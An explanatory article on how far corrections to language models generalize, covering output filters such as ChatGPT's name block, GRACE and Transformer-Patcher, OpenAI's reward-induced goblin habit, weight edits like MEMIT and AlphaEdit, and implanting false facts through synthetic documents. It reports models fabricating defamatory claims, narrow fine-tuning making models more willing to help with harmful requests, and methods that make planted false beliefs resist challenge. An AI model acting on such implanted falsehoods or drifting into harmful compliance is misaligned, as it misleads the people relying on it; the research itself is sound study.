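A carry-over of 0.5 is possible because the model might learn a rule that works for short words but not long ones, or solve some fresh questions while repeating memorised answers to others. The result also depends on how much the fresh questions differ from the corrected ones. A correction for "strawberry" might reach "cranberry" but not "refrigerator", or cover single words but not whole sentences.

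Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, measured this mixture with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is who from what they say. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of a given size, then made small changes to the training puzzles and tried them again. Their memorisation score is

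$$\text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency})$$

where accuracy is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves, and consistency is the share of those that it still solves after a change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after a change, the score is $0.9 \times (1 - 40/90) = 0.5$.

Scores on the training puzzles reached about 0.5 for puzzles with eight people, which shows heavy memorisation. But training on puzzles of one size generally improved the models' results on other sizes, which they couldn't have memorised. As training went on, Llama memorised more puzzles, but a larger share of its correct answers also survived changes to the puzzles. Both could increase because it was solving more puzzles overall.

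The models did better on puzzles with new wording than on puzzles with a new logical statement, and they got almost nothing right when the puzzle made knights the liars. Whether their training looks like a patch therefore depends partly on which variants the tester picks.

### Why the corrected examples can't settle it

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that training a model until it gets every corrected example right can't guarantee a general correction, because many different models fit the same examples equally well.

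Training on examples brings the model's probabilities, $q$, closer to a target, $p$, which describes the examples. A standard measure of the remaining mismatch is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum weights each possible text $x$ by $p(x)$. If a question does not appear in the examples, $p(x)$ is zero for every text that contains it, so the model's answer to it does not affect the total. Two models can therefore both reach a mismatch of zero while disagreeing about every question outside the examples. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer.

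Suppose the only training example is that "strawberry" has three "r"s. A model could learn to answer correctly by counting letters, by answering "three" for any berry, or by recognising that exact question. More training on the same example can't show which method the model has learned, because all three give the right answer.

Ye and colleagues took the idea from *Position* (2024), in which Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues demonstrated it on a very small scale. They trained small language models on strings such as "aabb", which follow two rules: the numbers of "a"s and "b"s are equal, and no "a" comes after a "b". Then they gave the models openings such as "abaa", which break the order rule and so never occurred in the ordinary training data, and checked whether the models would still make the numbers equal.

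Models with ordinary training followed the equal-numbers rule after such openings 44% of the time. The researchers trained other models with extra examples that either broke or followed the rule after these openings, and those models followed it 0% and 83% of the time, respectively. All three kinds of model had almost the same loss (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary strings, at 0.0215, 0.0223 and 0.0199, so nobody could have predicted such different behaviour from their losses.

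Reizinger and colleagues show that a similar problem remains when a question's probability is tiny but not zero. Rare texts add so little to the total loss that two models can have almost the same loss and still treat those texts very differently. The problem can therefore remain even if real training data are so varied that few questions have a probability of exactly zero.

The argument implies only that fitting the examples doesn't guarantee a general correction, not that general corrections are unlikely. Nothing in ordinary training rewarded the equal-numbers rule on broken openings, yet models with that training followed it far more often than untrained models, which never did. Something besides the examples must have favoured that solution.

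### What decides how far a correction reaches

The most direct remedy is to add variants to the training examples, so that a model can no longer fit them all by memorising one answer. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences about fictional celebrities, such as one that names Daphne Barrington and then gives a film she directed. When they gave the model the description and asked it to choose the name, its accuracy was near zero. They then had a language model write rewordings, reversals and other inferences from the same sentences. Adding these to the training data raised accuracy almost to the maximum. The extra text contained no new facts about the celebrities, but it spelled out consequences that the model had not learned to draw. The drawback is that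 someone has to anticipate which kinds of question matter.

The training method also favours some solutions over others. A method that changes only one layer of a network can't reach a solution that needs changes elsewhere. Routine settings can matter too. When Ye and colleagues lowered one editing method's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, the edits still worked but disturbed other answers less. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in fine-tuning in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on worked solutions to maths problems and then tested it on science questions. It scored 60% after training on 2,500 solutions eight times each, but 47% after the same number of training steps on about 20,000 solutions used once each.

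Finally, a correction can build on abilities that the model already has. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Its score rose from 78% to 92% on a maths test and from 38% to 44% on a coding test. The solutions included checking steps and abandoning bad attempts, habits that are also useful outside the game. Weaker models gained little or got worse from the same kind of training, and tended to copy the length of the solutions but not the useful habits.

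Anthropic's old instruction to number each letter could work for any word partly because a model that can already spell a word out and count a list only needs a reminder to do both.

### The same method can reach near or far

A correction in the prompt can generalize better than one made by changing the weights. Lampinen and colleagues found this in their experiment with celebrities. Plain fine-tuning produced something close to a patch, but with all the training sentences in the prompt and the weights unchanged, the model answered almost every reversed question correctly. However, a fact at the start of the prompt can also influence unrelated answers, as IKE's low locality shows.

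Researchers have had a similar argument about whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, generalizes less well than reinforcement learning (RL). The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) traces the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" to a 2025 study in which fine-tuned models got steadily worse at unfamiliar versions of a card game and a navigation task. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues attribute much of that failure to training data in which the instructions never changed. When the data included varied instructions and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL on their tests.

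Reinforcement learning also tends to use more attempts at each problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both used the same total number of attempts, and better when they also carefully mixed the sources of the examples. So the choice of training method is poor evidence of how broadly a correction generalises.

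### When a narrow correction is enough

A narrow correction is the right choice when a wrong answer is not a sign of other wrong answers. If a model names the wrong husband for the photographer Grete Stern, the error is probably isolated. The correction should carry over to rewordings of the question and to a few facts that follow from the answer, such as who her husband was married to, but there is no reason for it to change what the model says about other marriages.

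Legal removals can be narrow too. Pohl and colleagues include removing private information among the targeted changes developers may want to make. If a court ordered a company to stop its model from giving out one man's home address, the model should still be able to give the address of a museum. But the correction would have to work for every wording, language and indirect request. A patch that blocked only the question in the complaint would fail, even though the correction is meant to cover only one address.

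Arithmetic is different, because a wrong answer usually comes from a faulty procedure. If a model gets 17 × 24 wrong, a developer could store the answer, 408, but that would fix only one of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. Common sense is even harder to cover case by case. A stored answer to Smith's question about the banana and the angry cat would not help a model reason about other everyday situations.

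In cases like these, a patch can hide the fault by removing the symptom people would notice. If OpenAI's staff had simply filtered out the word "goblin" at the start, the faulty reward might have kept encouraging similar habits unnoticed. A patch is still useful as a stopgap, as the instruction in Codex was, provided someone keeps looking for the cause.

Faults in conduct also call for a general correction. A model that flatters one user about a bad business plan will probably flatter others, so fixing that one conversation does little. But training can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues study cases in which fine-tuning on a narrow, harmless task makes a model behave harmfully elsewhere. They propose that models store features in overlapping ways, so strengthening one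 also strengthens its neighbours, including harmful ones. Ren and colleagues saw a similar effect after training models only on maths. The models became better at reasoning in several subjects, but also more willing to help with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

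## How far do corrections stored beside the model reach?

A developer can add a filter, a memory or an instruction to correct a system without changing the model's weights. The model then answers as before whenever the correction doesn't apply. How far the correction reaches depends on which inputs trigger it and what it does once triggered.

### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the chatbot replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. The names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

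ChatGPT had made false statements about at least two of these men. It claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually a whistleblower. It also invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, a law professor. According to TechSpot, Hood threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI eventually added a hard-coded filter for his name. A report in the AI Incident Database also describes a filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user, and suggests that Hood's name was probably the first on the list.

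Outsiders could work out roughly where the filter was. Willison (2024) noted that the names worked in OpenAI's API, so the block was in the ChatGPT apps, not the model. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would write "David Meyer", which suggests that the filter matched an exact spelling. But 404 Media reported that ChatGPT also failed when users asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. These results are consistent with a filter that checked ChatGPT's replies, since a correct reply to the backwards request has to contain "David Mayer".

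A filter on outputs can therefore cover many ways of asking, unlike a table of saved questions. In *Transformer-Patcher*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe such tables as a common quick fix for bad predictions and say that the slightest rewording of the input can defeat them.

The name filter was still a poor match for its purpose. OpenAI presumably wanted to stop a few false claims, but the filter also blocked true statements about the same people and anyone who shared their names. Nobody could tell which David Mayer it was meant for. A false story about Hood could probably have got through if the reply identified him only by his job. OpenAI soon unblocked David Mayer, but the other five names still ended the chat.

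### GRACE: a lookup table inside the network

A memory can match questions more loosely by comparing the numbers that the model computes from them. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the layer before into a new list. Questions with similar meanings often produce similar lists. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) presents GRACE, a method that attaches a table of corrections, called a codebook, to one of these layers.

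The codebook starts empty. When the model makes an error, GRACE adds an entry with three parts:

- The key is the list of numbers that reached the layer when the model read the question it got wrong.
- The value is a replacement for the layer's output. The software adjusts it in 100 small training steps until the rest of the model turns it into the right answer.
- The radius sets how close a later question must be to the key to trigger the correction.

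For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key, $k_i$, and applies this rule:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h_{\text{in}}, k_i) < \varepsilon_i \\ f(h_{\text{in}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of numbers arriving at the layer, $d$ is the straight-line distance, $\varepsilon_i$ is the radius, $v_i$ is the stored value and $f$ is the original layer. Inside the radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. In models that write text, GRACE does this only for the last token of the prompt. Outside the radius, the original layer runs unchanged, so the answer is the same as it would be without the correction.

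GRACE also adjusts for errors that land close together. Suppose each new entry starts with a radius of 3. A new error 7 away from the nearest key gets its own entry. If it is only 4 away, the two regions would overlap, so GRACE compares the correct answers. If they are the same, it widens the old entry's radius to 6 and adds nothing. If they differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to 2, half the distance between the keys.

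Sharing entries in this way can save a lot of space. Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected 1,000 errors by a small question-answering model with only 137 keys. But GRACE needs at least one key for each distinct answer, so those errors had at most 137 different correct answers. The researchers also had GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, replace false sentences in biographies with true ones from Wikipedia. Almost every correct sentence was unique, so 1,392 corrections took 1,341 keys.

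This method is about as close as a neural network gets to a lookup table, because every question inside a radius gets the same stored value, however the questions differ. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID. The model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic would stay the same, although it should now be swine flu. However, a developer can inspect the table's entries and delete a bad one. In a speed test with about 4,500 entries, the model took only 1.32 times as long to answer.

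### Narrow and broad triggers

The radius largely determines whether a GRACE correction carries over to rewordings. To test this, Hartvigsen and colleagues divided the rewordings of each question into two groups, made 3,000 corrections with one group and tested the model on the other. Scores on the second group rose steadily as the codebook grew. A larger radius helped, but it also disturbed more of the model's other answers. Corrections at the middle layers generalised better than those at the last layer.

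That test was fairly easy, because the codebook could already contain several other rewordings of the same question. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after a single correction in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*. They collected cases in which models that can read images failed to recognise things like regional dishes and musical instruments. For example, they might correct a model that couldn't name a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, and then show it a photograph of a different nadaswaram.

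The table gives results as percentages for Qwen3-VL 8B, one of the three models tested. The last two columns show locality, or how well the corrections preserved the model's other answers.

| Method | Corrected question | Reworded question | New image | Unrelated text questions | Unrelated image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100.0 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 93.6 | 99.2 |
| Examples in the prompt (IKE) | 96.8 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 31.6 | 29.9 |
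| Second set of weights (WISE) | 100.0 | 97.0 | 96.1 | 93.5 | 57.4 |

GRACE's correction worked for the original question and image but hardly anywhere else, and results were similar for the other two models. Nikandrou and colleagues attribute this to the radius, which was too narrow to include a different photograph or wording. IKE, which retrieves examples of the correction and puts them in the prompt, worked almost perfectly on new wordings and images, but it also ruined about 70% of the unrelated answers.

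WISE keeps a second, edited set of weights beside the original and sends each input to one or the other. The version in the table learned from unrelated text questions when to use the original weights, and it protected answers to unrelated text questions much better than answers to unrelated image questions. Training it with unrelated images instead raised its score on unrelated image questions from 57.4% to 79.8%, but it then scored only 86.6% on the corrected questions and 78.2% on new images.

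None of these methods helped much with questions that depend on the correction. When Nikandrou and colleagues asked the models to describe the corrected objects without a picture, GRACE scored 21.3%. The model got the same score when only the part that connects images to the language model was fine-tuned. That part isn't used when there is no image, so GRACE probably didn't change the answers to these questions either.

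GRACE showed another weakness over a series of 250 corrections. It still protected unrelated answers but got worse at the corrected questions. Hartvigsen and colleagues had much better results with long series, but they used smaller, text-only models, and results from one kind of model may not apply to another.

### One neuron per mistake

Transformer-Patcher, the method of Huang and colleagues, stores each correction in a new neuron. A neuron here is a small unit that responds to certain inputs and then adds its own list of numbers to a layer's output. The original weights stay fixed, and the software trains only the new neuron. A wrong classification needs one neuron, while a written answer needs one for each wrong token. If $q$ is the list of numbers reaching the layer, the output becomes

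$$\text{new output} = \text{old output} + a\,v, \qquad a = \text{Act}(q \cdot k + b)$$

The numbers $k$ and $b$ determine when the neuron responds, and $v$ is what it adds. A common choice for the activation function $\text{Act}$ turns every negative number into zero, so the neuron has no effect when $q \cdot k + b$ is negative.

A GRACE entry covers a limited region around its key, but a neuron responds to everything on one side of a boundary, which could include many unrelated questions. Huang and colleagues therefore kept records of up to 40,000 other inputs and trained each new neuron to stay inactive on them.

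They also tried leaving this step out, which shows what it costs and what it buys. In their question-answering test, neurons trained without it corrected 94% of rewordings, compared with 82% for the full method. But the model's accuracy on ordinary test questions fell to 15% of its original level, while the full method kept it above 99%. (The 82% can't be compared directly with GRACE's 2% above, because the models and questions were different.)

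In a longer run, the corrections seemed to reach a little beyond rewordings. The original model would have made 2,766 mistakes on the questions, but Transformer-Patcher needed only 2,308 corrections, because some of them prevented later mistakes. But accuracy on a separate set of test questions fell by about 5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that this was because the two sets of questions differed.

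The model also grew by 4.5% during that run. They recommend adding neurons as an immediate fix and suggest that developers later fine-tune the model on the accumulated mistakes and then remove the neurons.

### Storing advice instead of answers

A stored correction can reach further if its content applies to more than one question. FBNet, a memory of user feedback that Tandon and colleagues built in 2021, stored general advice such as "Get in a car before driving", which a second model used to repair faulty plans.

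When the researchers supplied the right advice directly, FBNet produced exactly the expected repair 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a similar model without advice. The 38% figure understates its success, since many of its other repairs were also valid. Advice written for a different mistake lowered the score to 3%, so FBNet was using the content of the advice.

The harder test was whether old advice would help with new plans. Tandon and colleagues altered 72 test plans, changing a bus to a train, for example, or replacing a plan for lifting blinds with one for opening an oven door. They made sure that the original repair still applied. With advice retrieved from memory, FBNet repaired 16.7% exactly, compared with 6.9% without advice. That is about 12 plans instead of 5. (The paper's abstract gives the improvement as up to 7 points, but the detailed results show nearly 10.)

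FBNet repaired only 22.2% of the new plans even when it was given the right advice, so it often couldn't apply advice that it had. It also retrieved advice only if the new plan had a similarity score of at least 0.9 with an old one, where 1 means identical. "Get in a car before driving" applies to any journey by car, but FBNet wouldn't retrieve it for a plan too different from the trip to see an alligator.

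In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) wrote the trigger in plain language too. They use "patch" for any correction of the form "if this condition holds, then this follows", including ones meant to be general. Their patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good" should apply to "The tacos were the bomb" but not to a review that mentions a bomb in a restaurant.

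Their system has two added parts. One estimates the probability $g$ that the condition holds for a given text. The other makes a new prediction, $p_{\text{new}}$, which takes the stated consequence into account. The system then mixes this with the original model's prediction, $p_{\text{old}}$:

$$p = g\,p_{\text{new}} + (1 - g)\,p_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose the original model gives a review of some tacos a 20% chance of being positive. If the system gives the condition a 90% chance of holding, and the new prediction is a 95% chance, the combined prediction is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.875$, or 87.5%. If there are several statements, the system uses the one whose condition it rates most likely to hold.

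Murty and colleagues trained both parts on artificial examples before writing the corrections they wanted to test. Many examples contained invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next. The model could tell whether a "wug" meal was good only by reading the accompanying statement, so it had to learn to use the statements rather than memorise word meanings.

The system could then apply new statements without further training. Statements about slang raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2% on restaurant reviews containing words like "bomb" and "dope". The system got every example right in a separate test where those words had their ordinary meanings. On reviews with the word "star", two statements about low ratings raised accuracy from 93.1% to 94.5%. A simpler rule that searched for text patterns did worse than making no correction, partly because it marked a review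 as negative for deducting one star from an otherwise excellent visit.

Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to work as well as the statements about star ratings. It needed only 16 to work as well as the statements about slang, but the fine-tuned model then often misread the same words when they had their ordinary meaning. It had apparently learned that "bomb" is a positive word, which is a patch in the narrower sense.

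Recognising when a condition held was still difficult. In another task, the model had to tell whether a text described two people as married. Seven statements, such as one saying that a widow counts as a spouse, raised the model's F1 score (which combines how many marriages it finds with how many of its findings are correct) from 65.5 to 72.9. But six of the seven lowered the score when used alone, because the system relied on them for texts where they didn't apply. With all seven available, it could usually find a better match. Even so, among the answers that changed, the chosen statement applied only 42.9% of the time.

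Putting the statements in the prompt worked poorly in these experiments. The model was T5-large, which is small by current standards, but Murty and colleagues saw the same problem with GPT-3. They thought larger models might learn to follow such statements without extra parts, and developers now routinely rely on that ability when they write corrections in a system prompt.

### Two treatments for the goblins

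OpenAI used both an instruction and a change to training to correct its models' habit of mentioning goblins. The habit came from a reward that the company had meant only for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, a system prompt for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Mentions of goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

That didn't explain why other responses contained goblins at all. OpenAI's staff tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only when the prompt was present, but the words became more common without it too, by nearly the same proportion. The prompt couldn't confine the effect because training had changed weights that every personality shares.

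Reusing model outputs as training examples probably made the problem worse. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. They also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were justified.

Mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. This removed the prompt that triggered them most strongly, but the model kept the underlying tendency. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

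OpenAI fixed the training too late for GPT-5.5, so in Codex it relied on an instruction. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI publishes the Codex instructions with the software, and Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported on them before the company had explained why the model had a habit of mentioning these creatures.

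This instruction is much more flexible than the filter on David Mayer's name. A programmer working on a fantasy game can still get help with its goblins, provided GPT-5.5 correctly identifies them as relevant. The instruction also covers animals that aren't on the list. But it applies only in Codex, and it doesn't correct any other odd habits the same reward may have encouraged.

OpenAI's command for removing the instruction deletes every line of Codex's instructions that contains "goblins" and leaves the weights unchanged. If Codex then mentions the creatures again, the tendency must have been in the weights all along. There is good reason to expect this, because OpenAI's employees had noticed the habit in Codex before they added the instruction. However, OpenAI didn't publish counts with and without the instruction, so it is unclear how strong the tendency is or how reliably the instruction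 suppresses it.

The change to training could reach much further. A model trained without the faulty reward and the creature words should have less of the habit in every product, including software that uses it through the API without OpenAI's instructions. Removing the reward may matter more than filtering the words, since a model still rewarded for mentioning whimsical creatures could learn to use ones the filter had missed.

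OpenAI's April 2026 account includes no results for a model trained entirely after these changes. A good test would be to run such a model without the Codex instruction, give it ordinary and playful prompts, and count the creatures it mentions that have nothing to do with the prompt.

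## Does a model use a fact that has been edited into its weights?

A model can often use an edited fact to answer related questions, but this depends heavily on how researchers insert and test the fact. OpenAI's lasting repair for the goblins was to change how it trained a whole model. A weight edit is a much smaller change that usually replaces one fact with another. The best-known editing algorithms succeed almost every time on standard tests, but they often tie the new answer to a name, so the model favours that answer even when someone asks about something else.

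### Facts as keys and values

Most of these algorithms belong to a family called locate-then-edit. Researchers first look for the weights that matter most when a model recalls a fact, then change them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, an influential example. A GPT model continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The paper's experiments linked this kind of recall to the model's middle layers as they process the end of the subject's name.

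Part of each layer turns the incoming list of numbers into another list, the key $k$, then multiplies the key by a table of weights, $W$. This produces a value, $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the numbers it passes on. ROME treats this part of the layer as a store of facts, in which the key represents the subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value carries information about it, such as its city. If this is right, a researcher can change the fact by changing $W$ so that the same key produces a different value.

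MEMIT, a later method that can insert thousands of facts at once, finds the new value by gradually adjusting the model's activations at the end of the subject's name until the model gives the desired answer. To get the key, it runs the subject's name through the model with several different random openings before the name and averages the results.

### Calculating the change

Suppose a key has only two numbers and a value has one. The weights are $W = (2, 1)$ and the subject's key is $(1, 0)$, so the layer returns 2. To make it return 5, an algorithm could add 3 to the first weight. But this would also unintentionally raise the value for another subject, whose key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, from 2 to 3.8.

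MEMIT tries to limit this kind of damage. In the form that Ye and colleagues give, it calculates the change as

$$\Delta = R K^{\top} \left( C + K K^{\top} \right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V - WK$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $W$ is the existing table of weights, and $\Delta$ is the change that the algorithm adds to it.
- $K$ has one column for each new fact, containing the subject's key.
- $V$ has one column for each new fact, containing the value that the key should produce.
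- $R$ is the gap between those values and the ones the layer produces now.
- $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, multiplied by a setting that controls how strongly the calculation protects existing facts.
- $\top$ means swapping a table's rows and columns, and $-1$ means taking its inverse, which is the equivalent of division.

$C$ is large for combinations of weights that ordinary text often uses, so MEMIT changes those combinations less. The method also spreads the change over several layers. With five layers, the first supplies a fifth of the adjustment, the second a quarter of what is left, and so on until the last supplies the rest.

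### What AlphaEdit adds

MEMIT only discourages changes that affect existing facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule them out. Their method samples about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, collects the keys in a table $K_0$, and looks for directions that those keys hardly use. It then builds a matrix $P$ that removes every other part of the change, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

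The layer therefore returns the same values for the protected facts as before. Another term in the calculation protects facts that the researchers inserted in earlier rounds.

In the two-number example, the only direction that the second subject's key doesn't use is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Changing the weights by $(3, -2.25)$, which lies along that direction, still raises the first subject's value from 2 to 5 but leaves the second subject's value at 2. That direction is then used up, and no others are free. Real layers have thousands of directions, but they can run out too.

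The protection is only approximate. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the protected keys use it very little. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9% of the edited prompts, compared with 65.7% after MEMIT. The researchers also tested prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same. The unedited model gave the right answer a higher probability on 89.5% of these, but this fell to 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT.

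### How an edit becomes a shortcut

An edit can also disturb other facts about the same subject. Ye and colleagues tested this with edits such as changing the musician Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia. The edited model should still complete "The profession of Spike Hughes is" with "musician". The researchers measured how often it gave the inserted answer, "Philadelphia", a higher probability than the correct one. They did the same for questions about other people's origins. The table shows these error rates as percentages, and lower is better.

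| Model | Same subject, different question: unedited | After MEMIT | Different subject, same question: unedited | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 72.9 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4 | 70.3 | 16.2 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.3 | 75.3 | 13.8 | 18.6 |

These figures compare the probabilities of only two answers, so they don't show how often a model would write "Philadelphia", because it might write something else. But the change from a few percent to more than 70% is too large to ignore.

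The problem arises partly because MEMIT calculates its key from the subject's name, preceded by random text, without including anything about where the person is from. The calculation therefore fits the intended fact, "Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia", no better than a cruder rule, "Spike Hughes means Philadelphia". Researchers call this subject overfitting. The correction affects too many questions about that person, but may still fail to reach questions whose answers depend on it.

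A high learning rate makes this worse. Ye and colleagues lowered the same setting to protect other answers. MEMIT normally uses a rate of 0.5 when it searches for a new value, which produces numbers far outside the model's usual range. With a rate of 0.01 and 100 steps instead of 25, it did better on every measure compared than a version with three extra constraints meant to prevent overfitting.

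### When the model writes its own answer

Yang and colleagues found that scores fell from about 96% to 39% on average when edited models wrote their own answers, but some methods did much better than others. With Llama 3 8B, ROME fell from 98.7% to 69.1% and MEMIT from 96.7% to 64.9%. WISE, which keeps a second set of weights, fell from 91.0% to 12.1%, and GRACE, which uses a lookup table, fell from 99.9% to 1.8%.

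Much of the fall came from what the models wrote after the correct answer. In a separate test of 3,000 questions, ROME scored 95.4% when the researchers cut each answer to the length of the correct one, but 47.8% when they let the model write until it stopped by itself. For example, when asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Adding instructions to the prompt helped models stop, but ROME still fell from 78.3% to 55.6%.

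### Teaching a fact with 40,000 documents

A model that answers the edited question as intended may still not use the fact for anything else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). They chose false facts because the original model would usually give a different answer, which makes the effect of the new information easier to see.

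The facts fell into four groups. The first concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The second concerned earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. The third was technical claims that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and the fourth was obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs of supporting detail describing a world in which it was true.

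They then tried three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to accept each fact:

- **Prompting:** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- **AlphaEdit:** They broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one, for example by changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.
- **Synthetic documents:** A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

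To see whether the model would use the fact, the researchers gave it practical tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. They also asked about consequences without mentioning the fact, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. They asked for rough estimates too, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which might be larger if hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

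Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well on these tasks, except with the obvious falsehoods. AlphaEdit did poorly, often changing the answer about one part of a fact without changing answers about the rest.

### Challenging the model

The difference between prompting and documents appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the model. They told it that someone had trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find errors in text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.

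The prompted model often stopped asserting the fact. The model trained on documents usually kept asserting it, and sometimes answered objections with details from its training. But its answers weren't always consistent. After training on the false law of gravity, it used the inverse-cube law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text about it.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, on six of the false facts and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. Once the model had started reasoning from the true or false version of a fact, it rarely switched to the other. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning what they have learned, so a future model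 might do better.

### Looking inside with probes

The researchers also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model. They trained one on 200 statements, some true and some false, and then gave it the implanted facts. Whether the facts were implanted by prompting or by documents, the probe usually classified the implanted version as true and the original as false, except, again, when the implanted version was obviously false. But the prompted model passed this test and still did not keep to the implanted facts under pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how durable a correction is.

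In a second, stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and also tested 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on all the events after the end of the training data and on three of the five earlier events.

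The probe missed facts that the model had little basis for rejecting. The model's training data contained no evidence about the later events, and the model often accepted the false versions even before it was edited. A successful probe is also hard to interpret, because it may be detecting something other than truth. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise, which seems to have helped the probe recognise facts from them.

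### Why varied documents worked, and where they failed

Varying the training documents helped models use the fact more than it helped them repeat it. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to work out a consequence of the fact.

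This fits the argument that many different models can match the same training examples. A model can learn to reproduce 40,000 paraphrases by memorising one description. Recipes, textbooks and equipment manuals are much harder to predict that way, because each uses the temperature for a different purpose. Models trained on documents in English also gave answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean that were consistent with the false facts.

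The documents also had to be clear and consistent with one another, but they didn't have to look real. Changing the people and institutions they mentioned made almost no difference. Even labeling a document at the top as fake and meant to make a model believe something false had little effect, except with the obvious falsehoods. A developer who uses this method for a real correction therefore needs to check the documents carefully, since the model may learn their errors too.

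AlphaEdit couldn't use all this detail because it needs a short subject and a short answer, and many of the claims only made sense with more context. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short but doesn't identify the amendment. If the researchers added the place, year and topic, the extra words became part of the key, so the edit no longer applied cleanly to the amendment. Making more edits for each claim didn't consistently help.

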